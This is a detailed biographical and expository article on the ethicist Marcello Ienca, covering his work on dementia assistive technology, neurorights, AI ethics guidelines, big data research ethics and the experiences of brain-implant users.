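# Marcello Ienca: training, research posts and advisory work in the ethics of AI and neurotechnology

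## Where did Ienca train, and what came out of his research in Basel?

Marcello Ienca (born 1988) is a philosopher and bioethicist who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence and of devices that read or alter brain activity. He is Professor of Ethics of AI and Neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The board of the International Neuroethics Society, the field's scholarly association, chose him as the society's president for two years from 2026, as the International Brain Initiative reported in *Dr. Marcello Ienca is selected to be the next president*. He owes much of his reputation to a 2017 paper in which he and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights for the brain and mind.

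His posts, mostly as TUM's *Prof. Dr. Marcello Ienca*, the university's profile page, lists them:

- Until 2018: doctoral researcher, Institute for Biomedical Ethics, University of Basel
- From about 2018: postdoc and then senior researcher, ETH Zurich, where he co-wrote a review of the world's AI ethics guidelines
- 2021: visiting scholar at the University of Oxford, and founder of the Intelligent Systems Ethics Group at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne
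- Since 2023: professor at TUM

Much of this work concerns neurotechnology, which means devices and software that record, interpret or alter nervous system activity. Examples include electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which pick up the brain's electrical signals through the scalp, and deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a neurotechnology that links brain signals directly to a computer or machine, so that a paralysed person can, for example, steer a wheelchair by brain activity alone. Neural data are the recordings that such devices make of the brain or nervous system, together with whatever analysts can infer from them. Neuroethics is the study of the ethical questions that brain research and neurotechnology raise.

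### Education and early prizes

Ienca came to bioethics from philosophy and cognitive science. According to his profile at EPFL in Lausanne, he took a first degree in philosophy at La Sapienza in Rome and the Free University of Berlin in 2011, then a master's on the cognitive science track at Berlin's Humboldt University in 2012. He spent 2012–2013 as a visiting scholar in the departments of neural science and philosophy at New York University. In 2014 he completed a second master's, in bioethics, on a joint European Erasmus Mundus programme run by KU Leuven, Radboud University in Nijmegen and the University of Padua.

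He wrote his doctoral thesis in Basel's Faculty of Medicine, which helps explain why it contains device surveys and interviews as well as philosophical argument. His four advisers were Bernice Elger, who led the bioethics group; Reto Kressig, who holds the chair of geriatrics; Fabrice Jotterand, a bioethicist with a second post at the Medical College of Wisconsin; and Pascal Borry of Leuven. The Basel repository dates the thesis to 2017, while his TUM and EPFL profiles date the PhD to 2018. Candidates often submit in one year and graduate in the next, which may explain the difference.

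Ienca won the Sonia Lupien Award for Social Responsibility in Neuroscience, from a clinical research institute in Montreal, in 2015 according to his TUM profile and in 2017 according to his EPFL profile. He also won the Portuguese Pato de Carvalho prize in 2017 and the Vontobel Award for Ageing Research, from Zurich, in 2018. Basel's medical faculty gave him its dissertation award in 2021, some years after he had finished.

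### The thesis on dementia and assistive devices

Ienca's 439-page thesis, *Intelligent technologies for the aging brain* (2017), is about intelligent assistive technology, which includes robots, sensors and other computing devices that help older or disabled people live and receive care. Engineers were producing more and more of these devices for people with dementia, but patients and doctors knew little about which ones existed or how well they worked, and adoption was reportedly low. Ienca wanted to know which devices were available, what hindered their use, and what ethical problems they might raise.

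The thesis grew out of a larger project, the University of Basel's *Assistive Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Dementia and Age-Related Cognitive Decline*, which Elger led from 2015 to 2018. Its planners estimated that long-term and institutional care for dementia cost Switzerland 6.9 billion francs a year. They set out to index the available devices, gather information from Switzerland, Germany and Italy on how the devices affected users' quality of life, and learn what patients and caregivers thought of them.

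Ienca and six co-authors published a systematic review for the index in 2017. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019), on which Ienca was senior author, reports its main numbers. The team found 539 devices with possible uses for older patients with dementia, compared with 58 in a 2009 review. The two reviews may not have searched equally widely, so the ninefold rise is a rough measure of growth. The devices ranged from aids for daily tasks such as dressing or cooking to health monitors, emergency alarms, mobility aids and companion robots. Only 40% came from a user-centred design process, meaning that the developers had involved the eventual users while they could still change the product.

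In a second review, *Ethical Design of Intelligent Assistive Technologies for Dementia* (2018), Ienca, Wangmo and colleagues screened the devices for signs that developers had explicitly considered ethical questions. They found none for 67% of the devices. Developers who had considered ethics mostly thought about respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and gave much less attention to privacy and fair access. The reviewers suggested that this neglect might be one cause of low adoption. Their count can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether devices whose developers had considered ethics reached more patients.

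Ienca also interviewed 20 of the 24 doctors, nurses, care managers and researchers he contacted: ten in Switzerland, six in Italy and four in Germany. He spoke with each for about half an hour, in German, Italian or English. Wangmo and colleagues sorted the ethical material into four concerns: whether patients can consent, who controls the data, who can afford the devices, and whether machines will displace human contact. Most interviewees favoured advance directives, in which people record their wishes about monitoring or robots while they still can. Some added that patients who later show distress should be able to override their earlier consent.

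The twenty professionals interviewed, six of them psychiatrists, disagreed about robot pets. One doctor felt that giving a patient a robotic seal was a kind of deceit and an affront to dignity. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem as long as the patient felt comfortable and the robot was not used to replace people. The study does not include the opinions of patients, which the Basel project had also set out to collect.

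Earlier studies had pointed to obstacles such as high prices and uncertainty about when a device helps. In his thesis, Ienca added weak clinical validation, poor transfer from laboratory to clinic, and flaws in data security. He recommended that developers involve users from the start, and that regulators pursue the clinical benefits while limiting unintended risks.

In a paper with three of his advisers, Ienca turned the first of those recommendations into a method. *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies* (Ienca, Kressig and colleagues, 2017) contrasts reactive ethics, in which ethicists judge a finished product, with proactive ethics, in which they help to shape it. Reactive review lets everyone concentrate on real problems instead of guesses about the future, but it comes when there is little room left to change the device, and it casts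 ethicists as critics of the engineers' work. The proposed alternative combines user-centred design with value-sensitive design, which builds chosen human values into a product throughout its development. One example in the paper is the BCI Anonymizer, a system that other researchers devised to put privacy protection into the headset. The paper's model for the whole approach is the Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive devices. The competition illustrates the approach well but doesn't test whether it raises adoption. When the paper appeared in November 2017, Ienca already listed an ETH Zurich laboratory beside his Basel address.

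### Hacking a brain-computer interface

Ienca also worked on data security. He had published on BCIs and computer security in an Italian bioethics journal in 2014, and in 2016 he and Pim Haselager, a researcher at Radboud University, published "Hacking the brain". They coined the term "malicious brain-hacking" for attacks on people who use neurotechnology, by analogy with attacks on computers. Ienca and Andorno (2017) summarise the scheme in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. A BCI repeatedly measures brain signals, decodes them into a command and returns feedback to the user. An attacker who breaks in at any of these stages could add noise until the user loses control, or override the signal and take over the wheelchair or phone it controls. In 2018, Ienca and Haselager wrote an article with the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel on leaks of brain data from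 consumer devices. A year later the three published a reply to Anna Wexler's "Separating neuroethics from neurohype", so Ienca had met the criticism that neuroethicists oversell the dangers well before the dispute over neurorights peaked.

### Four proposed rights

Ienca and Andorno asked how human rights law, which made no explicit reference to neuroscience, applied when a stranger tampered with the signals between a brain and a machine. They began with what laboratories could already do. In one experiment, researchers used brain scans to tell, with 70% accuracy, whether a person secretly intended to add or subtract two numbers, where guessing would give 50%. In another, a computer identified 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to 75 acronyms. Ienca and Andorno granted that scanners do not literally read thoughts, but argued that the inferences were already good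 enough, and the devices cheap enough, for the law to prepare.

They took genetics as their precedent. UNESCO's declarations of 1997 and 2003 had adapted old rights, such as privacy, to genetic data and created a new one, the right not to know one's own genetic information. They thought neurotechnology called for the same treatment and proposed four rights.

Ienca and Andorno took the right to **cognitive liberty** from earlier writers, including Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg. Bublitz had defined it as a right both to alter one's mental states with neurotechnology and to refuse to. Ienca and Andorno adopted only the right to refuse coercive uses. They thought this was insufficient on its own, because someone can record or influence another person's brain without coercion if that person never notices.

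**Mental privacy.** This right protects people against illegitimate access to information from their brains. The two authors conceded that existing data protection law could in principle cover neural data. They wanted to go further, arguing that privacy law protects information a person has already given out in some form, whereas information in the brain is hard to separate from its source. They called this the "inception problem" and concluded that the law must protect neural activity itself. They also pointed out that people consciously filter what they disclose, but cannot do so for signals they do not consciously control.

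**Mental integrity.** The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a right to mental integrity, which Ienca and Andorno read as chiefly a right to mental health. They wanted it to also cover unauthorised changes to brain activity. They define a threat to mental integrity as an act that directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, happens without informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Hijacking a BCI fits this definition. They also applied the right to deep brain stimulation whose side effects outweigh its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with their definition because those patients have consented.

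The last right, psychological continuity, protects a person's identity and the coherence of their habits and preferences against changes that others make without consent. It differs from the right to mental integrity in requiring no proof of harm. In one study, more than half the patients with deep brain stimulation described feeling strange to themselves afterwards, and one said, "I feel like a robot". An attacker could deliberately change someone's impulses or moods by altering an implant's settings. Ienca and Andorno also extended the right to cover subliminal advertising. The case for a right specific to neurotechnology looks weakest there, because a hidden image reaches the brain through the eyes, as any advertisement does.

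Ienca and Andorno did not think any of the four rights had to be absolute. They saw good initial reasons for letting a court order a brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime, much as courts order DNA tests. But such a scan might violate the rule against forced self-incrimination. The European Court of Human Rights lets states make suspects provide evidence that exists independently of their will, such as blood, and it is unclear whether a memory is more like blood or testimony. They left that question to public debate.

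They also anticipated the objection of "rights inflation", that each additional human right weakens the rest. They cited the jurist Philip Alston, who had proposed in 1984 that a new right should express a fundamental value, add to existing law without repeating it, be able to win wide international consensus, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They stated that their four rights met such requirements. They argued at length that existing law leaves gaps, but they did not take the rights through Alston's criteria one by one. They gave the least attention to consensus, the hardest criterion to meet.

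### The dispute over neurorights

The word "neuroright" first appeared in a short article that Ienca and Andorno published alongside the paper in April 2017. About half a year later, 25 researchers led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering made their own appeal in *Nature*, and Yuste's campaigning led to the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University. The Initiative's list of rights differs from the Basel one and drew far more public attention. The table pairs the rights that Ienca later placed in the same family.

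| Ienca and Andorno | Neurorights Initiative |
|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Free will |
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Mental integrity | – |
| Psychological continuity | Personal identity |
| – | Equal access to mental augmentation |
| – | Protection from algorithmic bias |

Ienca assessed both in *On Neurorights* (2021). He wrote that the *Nature* article had greatly influenced legislation, most of all in Chile, but had moved the subject from legal analysis to advocacy without defining or justifying the rights it proposed. He objected that Yuste's group treated agency, free will and freedom of thought as synonyms. Agency and free will are abilities, and it takes a further argument to show that people are entitled to them. He added that algorithmic bias is a problem in finance and many other areas unrelated to the brain.

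His view of the proposal had also become more cautious, or at least more explicit. In 2017 he and Andorno had left open whether the law needed new rights or new readings of old ones. He now thought it simplest to treat neurorights by default as evolved readings of existing rights, and to call one new only if it passed tests like Alston's. Yet he concluded in the same article that neurorights add specifications "not merely repetitive" of existing law, which is one of the points those tests are meant to settle.

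The sharpest attack came five months later, when Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, called for lobbying on behalf of neurorights to stop. Ienca and Andorno had built on his account of cognitive liberty, and he and Ienca had co-written a paper in 2021. He criticized the Initiative's five rights as vague (he asked which of the countless theories of free will a court should apply) and detached from legal scholarship. He argued that courts and treaty bodies reinterpret human rights all the time, so the fact that nobody foresaw neurotechnology in 1948 does not show a gap in the law. He also objected that new rights take decisions away from democratic majorities. He thought neurorights in general reflected an exaggerated respect for the brain, since neural data are probably not very different from search histories or phone location records, which can be just as revealing.

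Much of Bublitz's criticism does not apply to Ienca and Andorno. He cites their paper only once, among the scholarly work on mental privacy, and his complaint that the Initiative ignored existing law could hardly apply to them, since they had worked through European case law on self-incrimination. His objection to a separate right to mental privacy does apply to them. He holds that the general right to privacy already implies mental privacy, and that anyone who wants a separate right must show why the mind differs in principle from, say, the bedroom. The inception problem partly answers him by giving a reason to extend protection to the recording of brain signals as well as the later use of the data. But a court could reach the same result by reading the existing right broadly, and under Ienca's own 2021 default it should try that first. Bublitz ended by recommending that scholars work out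 how existing rights apply to the new devices, so his method was closer to Ienca's than the tone of his attack suggests.

Later writers have mostly settled on that middle ground. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of legal reforms in the global South, treats the four rights as the field's most influential framework and notes that part of the literature prefers to see them as existing human rights in a new form. According to *Cognitive frontiers* (2025), legal and philosophical scholars now agree that lawmakers need to consider mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. That list omits psychological continuity, but Ienca and Cassinadri have since invoked it, along with mental integrity, to argue against removing a BCI from a patient who wants to keep it. Their argument, according to *Consent in flux* (2026), is that the implant has by then become part of how the patient thinks.

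## What did he work on at ETH Zurich with Effy Vayena?

Ienca next worked at the Health Ethics and Policy Lab of ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. The bioethicist Effy Vayena founded the lab in 2015 to study the use of genomics and big data in healthcare, according to *Effy Vayena*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Vayena has a doctorate in medical history and worked for several years at the World Health Organization. She first ran the lab at the University of Zurich and became professor of bioethics at ETH in 2017, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Effy Vayena*.

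Ienca joined at about the time of that move. *Big Data and Dementia* (Ienca, Vayena and Blasimme, 2018), published in February of that year, lists the lab as his only affiliation. He started as a postdoc and by June 2020 was a senior research fellow, the title on his slides for *Ethically conscious use of data and apps for pandemic response* (Ienca and Scheibner, 2020). In July 2021 the European Law Blog described him as a senior researcher and principal investigator, meaning that he led his own projects. One of these, on digital tools in the care of elderly people, continued his Basel research. He founded his group in Lausanne the same year but remained an affiliate of Vayena's lab. His EPFL profile from about that time lists 17 papers he wrote with her.

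### The review of AI ethics guidelines

In 2019 Ienca and Vayena published one of the first surveys of the world's AI ethics guidelines with Anna Jobin, a researcher in the lab with a background in sociology, economics and information management, according to RegHorizon's *Anna Jobin*. Companies, governments and professional societies were then issuing many such guidelines. The guidelines are soft law, meaning principles and recommendations that are not legally binding, and some critics suspected that companies wrote them to avoid real regulation. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the issuers agreed on what ethical AI requires. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version as "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines".

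No database of these documents existed, so the three researchers built their own collection. They began with four web pages that listed AI guidelines, which gave them 27 usable documents. Next they ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", using a private browser window to limit the effect of earlier searches. They checked the first 200 results of each search and added 28 more documents. They found another 17 through the texts and reference lists of the documents they already had, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related idea in its title or description, recommend some course of action on moral grounds, and be written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

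One researcher then read all 84 documents and attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these under headings from the ethics literature. For example, "explainability", "disclosure" and "communication" all went under transparency. The researchers then merged two of the thirteen groups into others, leaving eleven principles. The table shows how many documents contained each principle, next to the counts from *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a follow-up for the Council of Europe.

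| Principle | 2019 review (84 documents) | 2020 follow-up (116 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
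| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

In 2019 no principle appeared in every document, but the five most common each appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues took this as a sign that a global consensus might be forming around those five.

The counts are a rough guide to what the issuers cared about. The justice and fairness group took in about sixteen terms, from non-discrimination to redress, while the dignity group contained only the word "dignity". A group with more terms will match more documents even if the issuers value both groups equally. Some organisations also counted more than once, because the collection includes three reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, and two versions of an ethics guide by the engineering association IEEE.

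Issuers of guidelines often used the same word but wanted different things. Transparency was the most common principle, and some issuers took it to mean that people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions. Others wanted the people behind the systems to disclose information, but disagreed about whether that meant the source code, the use of the data, the system's limitations or the money invested in it. Most saw transparency as a way to prevent harm, though some valued it for legal reasons or as a way to win trust, and a few thought democracy needed it. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. A bank that explained each AI loan refusal to the customer but let no outsider inspect the system could therefore be transparent under one set of guidelines but not under another.

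The guidelines were equally vague about responsibility. Few issuers defined it, and issuers differed on whether it belonged to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. The software company Sage wanted to hold AI itself accountable in a human-like way, which several other issuers ruled out. Some principles also conflict in practice. Removing bias from a system often requires larger and more varied datasets, while privacy is a reason to give people more control over their data. The guidelines did not make clear which should take priority. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the next step was to turn principles into practice, and that a global agreement would have to leave room for cultural differences.

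They acknowledged that their search may have favoured documents in English. They also warned that other researchers might not find exactly the same documents, since scholarly databases don't index this kind of material. The United States and Britain supplied 34 of the 84 documents. Africa and South America supplied none, except through international organisations. The language rule may explain part of this imbalance, because it excluded anything available only in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese.

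### Later counts

Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise in February 2020 for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. They added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered, checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies, and excluded documents by intergovernmental bodies, which had supplied eight of the earlier 84. Again they found no principle common to all the documents, and the share of documents mentioning each principle hardly changed. This confirms the earlier results less strongly than it seems to, because they started partly from the 2019 collection and used the same eleven groups of principles.

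The follow-up added three documents from China and one each from Russia and Mexico, but still had none from Africa or South America. The two authors also found that 62 of the 116 documents explicitly called for promoting human rights or warned against violating them. The share was 58% among documents from Council of Europe countries and 50% among the rest.

Ienca and Vayena also distinguished two meanings of transparency. The first concerns algorithms, and whether experts can follow how a system reached its decision. The second concerns people, such as whether an agency admits to using AI or whether its overseers have a financial interest in the system. Companies tended to reduce transparency to the first meaning, while governments and non-governmental organisations more often had the second in mind. (Elsewhere the report attributes the preference for technical solutions to public bodies,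 which looks like a slip.) Ienca and Vayena warned that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules, and they advised policymakers to settle what the principles mean.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), a team based mainly at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, later assembled a larger sample for *Worldwide AI Ethics*. They gathered 200 documents, mostly from two public inventories, and included texts in Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese. They thought that many of the studies after Jobin's had used too few documents. They also paraphrased each document's own definition instead of sorting terms under sub-principles, because most of the texts came from Western Europe and North America and a fixed list of sub-principles might have carried that bias. The larger sample was still regionally imbalanced. One of the two inventories held 167 documents,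 none of them from Latin America.

Corrêa and colleagues also summarised two smaller reviews. In Hagendorff's set of 21 documents, accountability, privacy and justice each appeared in 77% and transparency in 68%. In a set of 36 by Fjeld and co-authors, fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. The same few themes recur in all these reviews, but their order depends on which documents the reviewers chose. Transparency came first in both Zurich counts but fourth in the two smaller reviews. Privacy appeared in just over half of the documents in the 2019 count and ranked near the top in both smaller reviews.

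The percentages in all these surveys describe the debate of the late 2010s. Jobin and her co-authors stopped collecting documents more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the European Union has since passed a binding law on AI. Their point that documents can use the same words for incompatible demands doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Health data and the pandemic

Most of Ienca's papers with Vayena were about health data. They wrote *Big Data and Dementia* with Alessandro Blasimme, another member of the lab, returning to the subject of Ienca's thesis. The three reviewed the research literature and the phone apps on sale, and concluded that large-scale data analysis might bring earlier diagnosis and better-targeted treatment for dementia but had not done so yet.

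A larger part of this work concerned who should check such research before it starts. In many countries an ethics review committee does this, weighing a study's risks and benefits and making sure that participants can give informed consent. These committees developed around medical studies in which researchers dealt with participants directly. Researchers who analyse millions of health records or social media posts never meet the people concerned and can rarely ask them for consent. In the United States, such a study may not need a committee's approval if the data are anonymous. In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published a study of "emotional contagion" among Facebook users. It drew heavy criticism, but US law had not required an ethics review.

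In *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research* (2018), Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues analysed 263 publications from five databases, looking for guidance that ethics committees could use. Privacy was the most common ethical concern, with 146 mentions, followed by informed consent with 49 and fairness with 34. Only 13% of the publications gave committees specific recommendations, and just five of those drew on empirical research such as surveys. The recommendations also conflicted, with some favouring simpler reviews and others stricter ones. Ienca and colleagues suggested that committees look beyond privacy and ask, for instance, whether a project benefits society, what control people have over their data, and whether anyone could reuse the data to do harm. They also noted that committee members had hardly been heard on the subject. Ferretti, Ienca and others later published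 *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees* (2021), a qualitative study from Switzerland.

The same year, Ienca, Vayena and fourteen co-authors proposed reforms in *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti et al., 2021). They wanted to keep the committees because these, at their best, offer independent advice from several disciplines. But they thought a single review at the start was a poor fit for big data, since researchers often cannot predict what correlations they will find or who will reuse the data. They proposed that committees also review studies of anonymous data and joint projects with companies, and look at some projects again after the results are in. Committees would train their members in data science or recruit specialists.

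All this would mean more work for committees. The same authors say these committees already have too many studies to read and often rely on unpaid members. Ferretti and colleagues suggested passing technical cases to a separate "data review board", but conceded that more boards could duplicate work and make it less clear who was liable for a decision.

The COVID-19 pandemic raised similar questions outside research. In April 2020 Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *On the responsible use of digital data to tackle the COVID-19 pandemic*, argued that large-scale data collection could help curb the disease, but that those collecting the data should not neglect privacy and public trust. Gasser, Ienca and colleagues (2020), in *Digital tools against COVID-19*, sorted the new tools into four types:

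- Proximity and contact tracing, which identifies people who have been near an infected person
- Symptom monitoring, which collects reports of people's health
- Quarantine control, which checks whether people stay where they have to
- Flow modelling, which estimates how populations move

They discussed the risks of each type separately and added ten steps for policymakers. The distinction matters because a flow model can work with totals for a whole district, whereas an authority enforcing quarantine has to identify and locate particular people. In their slides of June 2020, Ienca and Scheibner applied the principle of proportionality, under which an authority should collect no more data than its purpose justifies.

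### "Brain leaks" and the charge of hype

During his ETH years Ienca also returned to brain data, with collaborators from outside the lab. His 2018 *Nature Biotechnology* article with Haselager and Emanuel, "Brain leaks and consumer neurotechnology", concerns products such as EEG headsets for meditation or games. The three authors called for stronger safeguards, arguing that the spread of such devices put users' safety, security and privacy at risk. Ienca's TUM profile includes the article among five selected publications, but not the review of AI guidelines.

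Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of consumer brain devices, objected in the same journal in 2019. In "Separating neuroethics from neurohype" she warned ethicists against treating speculative abilities of the technology as if they were real. The three authors published a two-page reply that September. The same year Ienca and Vayena published a short piece on consumer neurotechnology titled "What Is It and What Is It for?", so he was also asking what these products actually did.

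Much of this disagreement is about what anyone could learn from a cheap headset's recordings. The experiments that Ienca and Andorno had cited in 2017 can't settle that, because they took place in laboratories. But the case for safeguards also depends on future abilities, since companies can store recordings and analyse them later with better methods. Ienca's 2018 review of health research cites a warning example from another field, a study in which software predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. If brain recordings ever prove as revealing, companies will already have the ones they kept. That is a reason to limit storage and resale now, even if Wexler is right about what the headsets can currently do.

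## What has he studied as a group leader in Lausanne and a professor in Munich?

Ienca set up the Intelligent Systems Ethics Group in EPFL's College of Humanities in 2021, the year he was also a visiting scholar at Oxford. EPFL described the group as "ERA-NET funded", referring to ERA-NET NEURON, a network through which national agencies jointly fund brain research. Ienca had won the grant while still at ETH Zurich. He kept the Lausanne group for at least a year after moving to Munich in 2023. In *The Hybrid Mind*, the abstract of an October 2024 talk, he still listed himself as its leader. By August 2025 TUM was calling him the group's former head.

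### The idea of a hybrid mind

The grant funded HYBRIDMINDS, a study of how people experience living with a brain device and how the law should respond. Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, coordinated the project. Ienca led the Swiss part, and the German partners were Surjo Soekadar, a Berlin physician who develops brain-computer interfaces, and Christoph Bublitz, the Hamburg legal scholar. ERA-NET NEURON's *HYBRID MINDS* lists the project as planned for 2021 to 2024, with a public funder in each country paying for its own researchers. The partners did not have to agree, and the project's publications include both Ienca's *On Neurorights* and Bublitz's attack on neurorights.

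The group defines a hybrid mind as a human mind functionally integrated with a neurotechnology, especially one that uses AI. The partners grant that minds have always been hybrid in a sense, since people think with the help of language, notebooks and other cultural products, but they see something new in devices that exchange information with the brain in both directions. An older deep brain stimulator delivers the same pulses until a doctor changes the settings, while a closed-loop stimulator records brain activity, interprets it with software and adjusts the pulses itself. The brain then responds to the adjustment. If a patient feels calmer afterward, it is hard to tell how much of the calm is the patient's own doing.

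Bublitz used the term "empersonification" for the idea that an AI device can be so closely involved in someone's mental processes that it functions as part of the person. On a panel described in the International Neuroethics Society's *Hybrid Minds* (2024), he explained that the idea matters in law because bodies, minds, physical objects and software come under different rules. Someone who destroys an implant might have damaged property or injured a person, depending on how a court classifies the implant. On the same panel, Chandler discussed a way of interviewing BCI users in fine detail about the mental "gestures" they make when communicating through a decoder.

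### What users of brain stimulation said

Before HYBRIDMINDS, researchers had rarely asked patients about these questions. The consortium reviewed 36 interview studies and found that most dealt with usability and other technical matters, while few covered agency or self-perception in depth. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, also noted that the research centred on people with Parkinson's disease who had deep brain stimulation. They expected devices that target mental states directly to affect experience more strongly, but many users of those devices are still in experimental trials.

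The consortium then interviewed more than 60 people in Germany, Switzerland and Canada who were being treated for movement disorders or psychiatric conditions. Some had deep brain stimulation, and others had repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses through the skull. According to ERA-NET NEURON, they described the device sometimes as a helpful tool and sometimes as an extension of themselves. They rejected the idea that it made them less responsible for their actions. They had great trust in the technology, and worried less about privacy when they could see that the treatment was working.

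ERA-NET NEURON's summary gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether nearly everyone or only a modest majority held these views. Ienca's (2026) slides for a hearing that March, *Nicht-medizinische Neurotechnologien*, give a higher number of interviews for the study. They list 106 qualitative and quantitative interviews and include users of BCIs for movement. The extra group and the quantitative interviews may explain the difference.

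At the same hearing, before Germany's national ethics council, Ienca said that a preliminary analysis of the interviews suggested many patients felt their illness had destroyed their identity and ability to act, and that the device helped them rebuild both, according to the transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026). This complicates the case he and Andorno had made for a right to psychological continuity, which drew on patients who felt estranged from themselves after deep brain stimulation. Both findings could be true, because a patient may feel estranged by an implant and still say it restored something when comparing life with it to life with untreated illness. But if a device can restore an identity, a law that protects people only from changes caused by devices is incomplete.

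Ienca illustrated the other half with a patient he had studied with Australian colleagues. Surgeons had to remove her brain implant after its maker went bankrupt, because leaving it in without maintenance carried too high a risk of bleeding and infection. Afterwards she no longer recognised herself as the person she had been. Ienca took this to support the view that people and their devices create identity together. But this is a single case, and because the patient also lost the device's practical help, her account can't show whether she had lost part of herself or something she depended on. Either way she was badly harmed, which is enough to support Ienca's practical point that someone needs to plan for implants whose makers go out of business.

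The answers on responsibility also need careful interpretation. Saskia Nagel, a professor of applied ethics at RWTH Aachen University, told the council that neurotechnology can greatly change the sense of agency, meaning a person's feeling of being the one who acts. People with a weaker sense of agency feel less responsible. The HYBRIDMINDS interviewees rejected the general idea that their devices reduce responsibility, but someone can sincerely hold that considered opinion while feeling less in charge of a particular movement or outburst. Such a feeling is much harder to detect in an interview than the opinion.

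These people were all patients, most with a serious condition that the device was meant to relieve. We can learn little from their answers about healthy people who buy a headset to concentrate better. Those buyers have no illness to recover from, so they cannot gain the main benefit patients reported, which was getting themselves back. The privacy finding is especially hard to apply to them, because patients worried less about their data when they could see a clinical benefit, and a consumer product may offer none. Patients also have doctors who owe them a duty of care. Three of the four HYBRIDMINDS leaders, Bublitz, Chandler and Soekadar, have since joined other researchers in calling for a moratorium on non-medical implants until their effects on the mind are properly understood. Ienca did not co-write that 2025 article, which appears in the Deutscher Ethikrat's programme for the hearing.

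Ienca's slides include the case of a 66-year-old woman with multiple system atrophy, a degenerative disease that can resemble Parkinson's. Deep brain stimulation surgery in 2019 helped her only a little, and despair over her disappointed hopes led her to attempt suicide. He used the case to argue for protecting people from unrealistic expectations. It is also a reason to ask how many respondents in any survey reporting high trust had been let down by their treatment.

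### The professorship in Munich

Ienca took up a post at TUM in 2023. It is officially a professorship, but the university's medical ethics website often uses the word "chair", as in TUM's *UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology*, and a job advertisement calls his group a laboratory. The post is in the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine, part of the School of Medicine and Health, and he is also the institute's deputy director. In 2024 he listed a second affiliation, with TUM's School of Social Sciences and Technology.

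His closest collaborator there is Georg Starke, a physician and philosopher who has followed much the same route. TUM's *Dr. med. Dr. phil. Georg Starke MPhil* lists a 2022 doctorate from Basel on trust in medical AI, a postdoc at EPFL and then a senior research post in Munich. In 2024 he and Ienca edited *Brains and Machines*, a book whose subtitle calls for a unified ethics of AI and neuroscience. Ienca's other co-authors at the institute include Jalal Etesami, who works on machine learning, the doctoral researcher Laura Schopp, and Lea Haag, with whom he and Starke reviewed ethical gaps in research on closed-loop devices.

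In *Nature Reviews Neurology* in 2025, Starke and Ienca argued that people's trust in AI-based neurotechnology depends not only on how well the devices perform but also on whether developers involve the people affected, communicate openly and answer for what goes wrong. A few conspicuous failures could do lasting damage to public trust, and neurologists can't prevent that on their own. According to TUM's *AI, neurotechnology and society* (2025), they also warned against treating trust as a substitute for regulation. Their own interviews support this warning, since patients who are already very trusting put little pressure on manufacturers to earn that trust, and regulators would be wrong to take it as evidence of safety.

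### Explanations that doctors can use

The AI guidelines that Ienca reviewed in Zurich differed on what transparency meant. In Munich he has tried to settle what it should mean for brain stimulators that use AI. His hearing slides cite a review of 161 uses of AI in neurotechnology, of which only 14 (9%) included any method for explaining the AI's output. The reasons he listed for this were limits on hardware and energy, the performance of the software, and the attitudes of the people involved.

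One such method is SHAP, which comes from game theory and assigns each input a number for its contribution to a model's result. Researchers used it to study why deep brain stimulation improves quality of life more for some Parkinson's patients than for others. The two inputs that stood out were the patients' scores on a questionnaire before surgery and a rhythm in their brain activity. Researchers can see from this what the model relied on, but a doctor choosing a stimulation setting for a patient may need other information.

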